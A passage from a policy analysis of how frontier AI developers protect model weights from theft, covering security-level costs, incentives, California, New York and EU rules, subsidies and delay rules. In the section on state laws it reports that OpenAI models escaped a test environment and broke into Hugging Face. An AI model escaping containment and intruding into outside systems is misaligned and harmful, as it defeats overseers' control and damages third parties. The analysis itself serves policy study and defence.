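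All three companies kept the right to do less if others did less. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether competitors adopted similar ones. OpenAI would lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it promised to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic reasoned in its 2025 policy that if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic doing the same would be small.

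Anthropic's reasoning matches the three-developer arithmetic. If a competitor's equally capable model is certain to leak, a developer's own care adds no protection against that capability. But each company may apply the clause to the others, and a company that expects its competitors to use theirs has a reason to use its own. The clauses and the security behind them would not determine whether all developers end up being careful or none do.

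### The price of the next level

Reaching SL3 does not seem to require new inventions. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific security measures, most of them adapted from an existing catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The measures address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible for attackers. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months. A company that began when RAND published the standard in August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027.

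SL5 is much less settled. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, includes building requirements that the US government uses for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. It also lists open questions on topics from cryptography to supply chains. The few published cost estimates are rough.

| Step | Estimate | Where it comes from |
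|---|---|---|
| Reaching SL3 | 262 measures in six to 12 months | RAND's design target in 2026 |
| Research needed for SL5 | Up to five years | RAND's view, as reported by Ladish in 2024 |
| Meeting SL5 | About a third of an AI developer's budget | Ladish's guess in 2024 |
| Building full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's estimate in 2025 |

None of these sources gives a cost for SL4, the level at which protection against ordinary state operations begins. This gap matters because SL4 is the next step for the leading companies.

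Ladish's guess lets us estimate how large the harm from theft must be to justify SL5. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year, so a third is $10 billion, and SL5 would cut the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. The spending is worthwhile only if a theft would cost society at least $100 billion on average. That would be true if one theft in ten led to a trillion-dollar disaster, but not if one in a hundred did. So someone can believe that developers should do much more to protect weights than they do now and still doubt that SL5 is worth its price today.

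In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that security burdens companies mainly by slowing research and delaying products, more than through spending on salaries and equipment. If fewer employees may use the weights, fewer can contribute to the project. If the company divides up what its staff know, fewer people look at each problem. No company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor when he wrote, so one that slowed its work by half, or annoyed its researchers until they left, could not survive commercially. Most measures are far less disruptive, so in his view companies tighten security bit by bit, doing as much as they think they can while staying competitive.

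Rosen also told the Financial Times that stronger security would slow development. The changes she has in mind include cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can see. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built prototype environments under extreme security and run its normal work in them to measure the lost productivity, but gave no figure. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which is easier than moving all its research there.

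Brundage is nonetheless optimistic about protecting weights, because the files are huge and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a limit on outgoing data lets a thief smuggle out only ten gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm. Copying the whole model would take 200 days, and a comparable free model might well exist by then. A thief who compressed the files or found several routes out would be faster. But a limit like this hardly interferes with researchers' work, whereas keeping ideas secret would require them to stop talking to one another. Thiergart points out that a valuable research secret may be only a few lines of code, too little for a data limit to stop.

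Some of the cost is also a one-off that companies could share. If three developers each build the same $300 million tool, they spend $900 million in total. Brundage suggests that companies take on different parts of the problem and publish the results, so that none has to solve everything alone. A published defence is a public good among developers, and each is likely to invest too little in it because the others benefit without paying.

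### What developers already gain from guarding weights

Developers would spend a lot on security even if they cared about nobody else. Models are expensive to train, and in 2025 Brundage expected training runs to soon cost more than Stuxnet, a state cyberattack that reportedly cost about $1 billion. A leak could embarrass a developer in front of customers who trust it with their data. AI Lab Watch mentions that strong security might also make a company the government's preferred supplier. Ladish points out that many people at these companies also don't want their models to hurt anyone.

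Developers' behaviour partly supports this. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time employees in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Its current defences include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and physical security keys. Ladish thought private incentives might carry companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

The theory predicts that companies will add security roughly until thieves no longer threaten their revenue. Criminals and competitors threaten that revenue, so companies should want SL3 out of self-interest. But a company may lose nothing when a foreign intelligence service quietly copies its model. Brundage similarly argues that a company may face no consequences if the public never learns of a break-in, even though users and national security suffer. The leading companies' lack of SL4 therefore looks like the undersupply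 of a public good, although high costs alone would also explain it.

It is harder to explain in the same way why developers are still short of SL3. A company has its own reasons to protect its most valuable asset from criminals and disloyal employees, and RAND thinks it could reach SL3 within a year. Fast-growing companies may have trouble keeping up with their own expansion, or managers may think that a theft is unlikely or, as Banerjee's doubts about resale would suggest, that it would cost them little. In any of these cases, better information might lead the companies to finish SL3 without anyone paying them.

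Most people who study the problem think developers do too little. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Nevo and Ladish agree. All three have careers in security, where people see the attacks that succeed, and none of them estimates the harm to outsiders. The case for more security against states is strongest for people who think a stolen model could contribute to a disaster. Someone who expects only some additional fraud for a few months may think current security is already enough.

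### What tighter security costs outsiders

So far we have assumed that security helps all outsiders except those who would have gained from a leak. But security can also harm outsiders in ways that a developer does not fully take into account.

Safety researchers need access to the newest models so that they can make them misbehave and learn to prevent it, or study their internal numbers to find out what they are doing. Isolating a model slows this work, and a researcher copying a large record of its internal activity may look much like a thief. In Gan's calibration, each month of safety research makes later models about 8 percent less hazardous. As a rough estimate, if security slowed safety research by a fifth for a year, 2.4 months of work would be lost and later models would be about 1.2 times as hazardous. If security slowed work on capabilities just as much, safety research would keep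 pace and the added hazard would disappear. It is not obvious which would slow more. Safety work may depend more on wide access, but a rule that slows the whole company also gives safety researchers more time.

Tight security also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. Anthropic published ten of its controls in August 2026 but blacked out caveats on six of them, and rud.is could not tell which six. The company has a good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the public then has to trust it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah, but a foreign state could bribe or hack anyone with that access.

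Strong security can concentrate power. If nobody can steal the best model, its owner alone decides who benefits from it and on what terms. If few employees are allowed to see what a model is used for, few can report abuse. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. These records could expose theft, but they could expose misconduct by managers only if someone other than the managers can read them.

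The measures for SL5 would narrow access further. Nevo proposes that the US government own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, which would give one government great influence over who uses the strongest models. Thiergart warns that American security clearances take too long for the industry, and that a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. If these staff were excluded, companies would lose people they cannot easily replace, and some of them might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

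These costs belong in the calculation alongside H. In the earlier example with three security levels, moving from SL3 to SL4 lowered the total cost to society by $454 million if a theft would cost outsiders $10 billion. SL3 would be better if slower safety research, weaker outside scrutiny and greater concentration of power together cost outsiders more than $454 million. Nobody has estimated these costs, and people who distrust the developer or its government will put them higher than people who mainly fear thieves.

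How much security interferes with research probably depends more on which measures a developer chooses than on the level of security. Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre, or requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, hardly affects a safety researcher who only needs to query the model, while isolating the whole research network interferes with nearly everyone who uses it.

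## Which rules would bring security closer to the level the public needs?

In the earlier example with three security levels, the developer stops at SL3. Moving to SL4 would cost it another $260 million and save it only $70 million of expected loss, leaving it $190 million worse off. SL4 is better for society if a theft would cost outsiders more than about $3.5 billion. A government could close this gap by making SL3 more expensive for the developer, making SL4 cheaper, or forbidding SL3. Liability to outsiders would make SL3 more expensive, but only up to what the developer could pay. Insurers might also make it more expensive by charging careless developers higher premiums.

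The first laws on the subject do something milder. They make developers write down how they protect their weights and then keep to it.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten matters, including cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". The weights of a hosted model presumably count as unreleased, since its customers never receive them.

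Those words cover every thief from a hobbyist to a foreign intelligence service, but they set no level of protection against them. A developer whose framework describes SL2 seems to comply as fully as one whose framework describes SL4. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. In the three-level example, the state would have to prove 190 violations before SL4 became the cheaper choice, or 19 under the earlier draft.

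The law also gives developers a reason to promise less security. California can fine a company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3, but not one that promises SL3 and reaches it. Company lawyers will presumably prefer modest or vague promises.

Enforceable promises may still help developers that want to improve security together. In the earlier example, three developers would each pay $85 million for better security only if they were sure the other two would. A published framework gives each some assurance about the others, because the law forbids materially false statements about following it. The law also protects staff who manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. An engineer who knows the promised controls don't exist is probably better placed than any official to catch a false statement.

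SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is close to H but mostly narrower. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage, so the law is not there to protect investors. Two million small frauds don't count either, because they aren't a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", which may exclude attacks by a gang that directs a stolen model step by step. The definition is wider than H in one respect. It disregards information that people could get elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of this general kind. A free open-weight model of equal ability therefore reduces H but not the risk as the law defines it.

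SB 53's duty to report thefts is also narrow. A theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it. If a spy copies a model and no one is hurt, the law does not require the developer to report it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) takes the same approach. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lists the same ten matters for a framework to cover, with the same wording about weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the Act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and may add reporting and publication requirements. If the office required each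 developer to publish an independently checked security level, developers would find it harder to hide weak security behind vague frameworks.

### What happened under the state laws in 2026

New York cannot yet enforce its RAISE Act. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and the final amendment in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

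The first public dispute in California was about paperwork. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group argues that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The law's weakness is that a complaint of this kind depends on how much the company promised.

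Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require better cybersecurity throughout a model's development, specifically to guard against models that get around a developer's internal controls. OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face. Controls that keep a model in would also hinder some thieves, since an escaping model and a thief both have to move data out of the network, but OpenAI did not mention foreign states in its request.

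On 16 November California sued OpenAI over that attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Nobody stole weights in this case, but if the state wins, it could try the same argument against a developer that stored dangerous weights carelessly. Such a suit would not depend on what the developer had written in its framework, and the Attorney General would act for outsiders who could not have afforded to sue.

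### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding about weight security. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, so a developer may show compliance in another way.

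A company that signs must set a security goal stating which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, external attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The list doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a leading developer would find it hard to claim that it doesn't expect attacks from them.

The company then has to take measures that meet the goal, or show that its alternatives work as well. They include:

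- a register of every place where it stores weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- limits on how fast data can leave through any software that can reach the weights;
- background checks on people who could get access;
- sandboxes, meaning sealed environments, that stop a model from copying itself out;
- outside reviews and simulated attacks, where appropriate.

It must also explain to the EU's AI Office why the measures meet the goal.

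The code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, as a summary by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes. That rule comes close to counting only marginal harm. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, many models would leave the code's security rules within a year of release. The cutoff is awkwardly abrupt, since the code fully protects a model just above the best open-weight one but not a model just below it.

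The AI Office can enforce the Act's rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Under the Act, fines for these models can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, that is $900 million, far more than the $190 million it would save by staying at SL3, so a credible threat of such a fine could change its decision. But the AI Office would first have to decide that SL3 was inadequate, and the code lets each company choose its own goal and criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a company in California uses only internally is probably outside it.

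| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers included | "Internal or external parties" | The same | Insiders, non-state attackers and others the company expects |
| Who chooses the level of security | The developer | The developer | The developer, who must justify it to the AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
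| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | AI Office |

### A standard that sets the level

A law could instead name the attackers that a developer must be able to stop. This would rule out SL3, so the developer's own loss from a theft would no longer determine how much security it bought.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that transparency cannot stop espionage and that the leading laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies. He proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to run safety evaluations, disclose the results and keep their most sensitive assets, such as weights, secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, vetted and cleared staff, and rules that treat the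 models as state secrets.

The tiers matter because a uniform standard can waste more than it saves. Suppose a developer guards five models separately, at the costs in the three-level example. Theft of one model would cost outsiders $10 billion, and theft of any of the others would cost them $300 million. Requiring SL4 for the dangerous model saves society $454 million, but requiring it for the other four wastes $225 million each, or $900 million in total. A rule that applied SL4 only to the dangerous model would save the full $454 million.

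A regulator then has to decide which models are dangerous. Arnold would look at how independently a model can act, how well it plans, whether it has military uses, and whether it keeps its goals when people try to change them. None of these criteria directly measures how much more harm a thief could do with the model than with free ones. Adding the European exemption for models that open-weight ones have overtaken would be useful.

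Checking compliance is also difficult. An inspector can check a system against RAND's list of SL3 controls, but a patient state agency may still break into a system that passes every item. The standard would need to require real break-in attempts as well as documents. It would also have to change as attackers improved, and legislatures rarely revise technical rules quickly. A law could specify the kind of attacker that developers must withstand and let a regulator set the required measures. American or European rules would still not bind a developer in China, and a thief who would accept any model of similar quality may target the developer with the weakest rules.

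### Public money and public facilities

Governments can also pay for some of the security, as they pay for street lamps. Nevo's proposal for reaching SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would have the White House lead a programme of two to three years. It has several parts:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would teach AI companies its techniques for finding weaknesses in software.
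- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended.
- The government would pay to adapt tamper-resistant hardware for commercial AI chips.
- Intelligence agencies would share what they know about foreign attacks, and speed up security clearances so that company staff could receive it.
- The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using the methods of a hostile state, and the companies would have to repair what they found.
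- The Defense or Energy Department would build small secure data centres before the full-sized, government-owned ones.

Nevo wants the tools to be ready before anyone has to use them. Developers could then work as usual until a model became important enough to need SL5, without having to wait years for protection at that point. The small data centres could run models but not train them from scratch. If a model turned out to be dangerous after training, its developer could move it to one of these centres instead of leaving it exposed or shutting it down.

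Sharing intelligence with developers could cost little and still change how much they spend on security. In the smooth version of the worked example, the developer spends $139 million because it knows that thieves have a 40 percent chance of success against an unprotected model. If it believed that chance was 20 percent, it would spend $69 million, and the real chance of theft would be 20 percent instead of 10 percent. Intelligence agencies may be the only ones who know how often states try to steal models.

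Brundage names two technologies that public money could speed up. The first, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of a chip, so that someone who controls the computer still can't read the weights. When he wrote, in 2025, it did not work at the scale of the largest models, and nobody had tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers. He suggests research grants, tax credits for chip companies, and a promise to consider these features when awarding government contracts. The second, which would most benefit less wealthy developers, is free, well-documented software that lets a company's staff use and fine-tune a model without access to its weights.

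Brundage compares this to countries with good nuclear security helping others secure their weapons, because almost nobody gains from an unsecured bomb. The comparison fits security tools better than buildings, since every developer can use a published design at once.

A flaw in a shared security tool would expose every developer that uses it. But in the earlier example with three equally capable models, a second leak added nothing to the harm, so what matters is the chance of at least one leak. That chance was about 3 percent when each developer had its own 1 percent chance of a leak, and it would be 1 percent if all three relied on one tool that failed 1 percent of the time. Thieves would concentrate on the shared tool, though, so its failure rate might rise.

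### Would this subsidise rich companies?

The developers who would benefit are wealthy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic early in that year. The essay still calls for financial help from the government, but also for the companies to invest in security research and share the results. Arnold describes public spending as a "co-investment" that would strengthen the leading laboratories financially. He presents this as an advantage, though smaller competitors and taxpayers might disagree.

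A plain subsidy can be expensive for the government. In the worked example, if a theft would cost outsiders $10 billion, the best security budget is $371 million. To get the developer to choose that budget, the government would have to pay about 90 percent of every dollar spent on security, or $335 million in total. The developer's own spending would fall from $139 million to $36 million, and counting its lower risk of theft, it would be $193 million better off. Society as a whole would still gain $688 million, because the subsidy is a transfer. The objection to the subsidy is therefore about who pays, which people can reasonably care about even when society gains overall.

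The government could pay only for security beyond the $139 million the developer would have spent anyway. This would cost the government about $209 million, and the developer would gain $67 million. But officials would have to know how much the developer would have spent without help, and the developer would have an incentive to mislead them. A legal standard avoids this problem by making the developer pay, as a factory pays for its smoke filters.

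Developers could also pay for the public part themselves. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, New York's new office is funded by fees from the developers it supervises. A similar fee could pay for shared research, so that no company could save money by leaving the research to its competitors.

The large data centres are harder to justify. Suppose one costs $30 billion, protects the best models of several companies, and cuts the yearly chance of a leak by ten percentage points for ten years. Ignoring interest and running costs, it pays for itself if a theft would do $30 billion of harm on average. That threshold is much lower than the $100 billion needed when one developer spent a third of its budget every year, because the companies share the building. The small pilot centres would risk much less money and show whether the rest was feasible.

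### Legal protection with a condition

American law already refuses to protect the trade secrets of owners who took no reasonable measures to keep them secret. A stricter version would let a developer collect damages for stolen weights only if the developer had reached a stated security level, such as SL3. SB 53 has no such rule. In that law, trade secrets are mainly a reason for developers to redact parts of what they publish and for officials to handle reports carefully.

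Ordinary legal protection lets developers spend less on security, but attaching a condition to it could fix this. Suppose the threat of a lawsuit halves the chance of theft at every security level, thieves know whether a developer qualifies for protection, and a theft would cost outsiders $10 billion. The table applies these assumptions to the three-level example, with the social cost in millions of dollars.

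| Who can sue a thief | Level the developer chooses | Chance of theft | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | SL3 | 0.10 | 1,160 |
| Every developer | SL2 | 0.125 | 1,325 |
| Developers at SL3 or above | SL3 | 0.05 | 650 |
| Developers at SL4 or above | SL3 | 0.10 | 1,160 |

If every developer can sue, this developer drops to SL2, and the public ends up worse off than without the law. Allowing only developers at SL3 or above to sue keeps it at SL3 and adds the law's deterrent effect to that security. Requiring SL4 achieves nothing, because the developer would rather give up its right to sue. SL4 would cost it $415 million in spending and expected loss even with that right, against $240 million at SL3 without it. The condition can keep a developer at a level it nearly wants anyway, but it can't push the developer up to the level that stops states, whose spies don't fear lawsuits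 in any case.

The rule would also help some thieves. In Rockwell, the competitor found with the drawings argued that their owner had been careless, and a detailed checklist would make that defence easier. A thief caught with the weights could search the developer's records for one missed item out of RAND's 262. Judges could require only substantial compliance, or the condition could apply only to damages. In the second case, a careless developer could still get an injunction or have officers seize the stolen files, which are the remedies that help outsiders.

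The condition would hurt small companies most if it applied to them. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if someone stole its secret. SL3 costs $140 million in the example, so the company would do better to give up legal protection. A larger competitor could then, without risking damages, pay one of the company's employees to take the secret. The public would gain nothing, because a small company's model is usually behind the best free ones. Limiting the condition to frontier models and large developers, with thresholds like those in SB 53, would leave everyone else under Posner's more forgiving test.

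### No model before its protection is ready

If a developer has to reach SL4 before it trains a model that needs SL4, the model's weights never exist behind weaker defences. Thieves can still steal research ideas and older models while the developer waits.

A rule like this has to cover internal use as well as release, because the company may have versions that are more dangerous than anything it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives as examples models without refusal training, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with extra hacking ability. It says developers should protect such models against the kind of attacker that SL4 is meant to stop, even if their public models get less protection. It also reports that in April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic opened it to a few selected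 users. They used the model but, as far as the essay reports, did not take the weights.

OpenAI has accepted part of the principle. According to the same essay, OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its "Critical" level or that the company expects to reach it. But some internal versions may never undergo the tests that would show whether they have reached that level, and others may be more dangerous than the company's public models without reaching it.

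The EU code goes further on paper. A company that signs it may continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the risks, including the risk of theft, to be acceptable. But the company sets the criteria itself, and it may strengthen security in stages as a model improves. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but it does not require the developer to wait.

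A delay rule changes the developer's reasoning more than a fine does. A developer deciding whether to buy SL4 normally compares the $260 million cost with the $70 million it would save in expected losses. Under a delay rule, it compares the $260 million with the value of having the model at all. If each month of waiting costs it $250 million, it would pay up to that much to have its security ready a month earlier. The regulator does not have to work out the right budget, but it does have to decide when security is good enough, and the developer will press for early approval.

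A company that waits alone could lose a lot of money. Gan's calibration, in which a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, allows a rough estimate. If one of three equal developers falls six months behind, its chance of winning commercial leadership drops from 33 to 24 percent. If leadership is worth $300 billion (an invented figure), the delay costs it about $28 billion. Outsiders would gain only a little, because two equally capable models would still be at SL3. If waiting cut one developer's leak risk from 10 to 3 percent and the others stayed at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 27 to 21 percent.

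If all three wait, none falls behind the others. A six-month delay would cost each developer about $1.5 billion, using Gan's figure of 0.25 percent a month for the cost of postponed profits, and would cut the chance of at least one leak from 27 to 9 percent. The delay alone would be worth its cost if a theft did at least $25 billion of harm on average, though the harm would have to be greater if customers lost much by waiting. That is a high threshold, so a delay rule makes sense for the few models that could contribute to a disaster but would be excessive for most others.

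The rule also needs a way to predict what a model will be able to do, because its abilities appear during training. A threshold of 10^26 calculations of training computation is easy to check but would cover every frontier model, dangerous or not. Tests on partly trained versions would be more accurate, and the developer would have to stop training if a test showed that its security was too weak for the finished model. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a developer has stopped, so enforcement would depend on inspectors and on staff who report violations. Developers in other countries would keep working during the pause. Nevo's small data centres could shorten the pause by letting a developer run a finished model there while it improved its own buildings.

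The table scores each instrument on three questions.

| Instrument | Does it reflect H? | Does it work against state thieves? | Does it bind all developers at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Partly. They define catastrophe by harm to people, but the developer chooses its security | Only if the developer promises it | Yes, for large developers that the laws reach, but each is bound to its own framework |
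| EU code | Partly. It exempts models that a free one has overtaken, but companies set their own criteria | Only if the company's goal includes states | No. Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU |
| Legal standard at a set level | Yes, if the level rises with the danger of the model | Yes, at SL4 or above, as far as SL4 works | Yes, within one country or bloc |
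| Public research, intelligence and facilities | Yes, if the government budgets for harm to outsiders | Yes, and more than private spending, because agencies know how states attack | No. It helps every developer that accepts it and obliges none |
| Conditional trade-secret protection | No. It works through the developer's own loss | No | No. A developer can give up its right to sue |
| Delay until security is ready | Yes, if it applies only to dangerous models | Yes, during the wait, and afterwards as well as the security that follows | Only through a law or agreement, and not abroad without a treaty |
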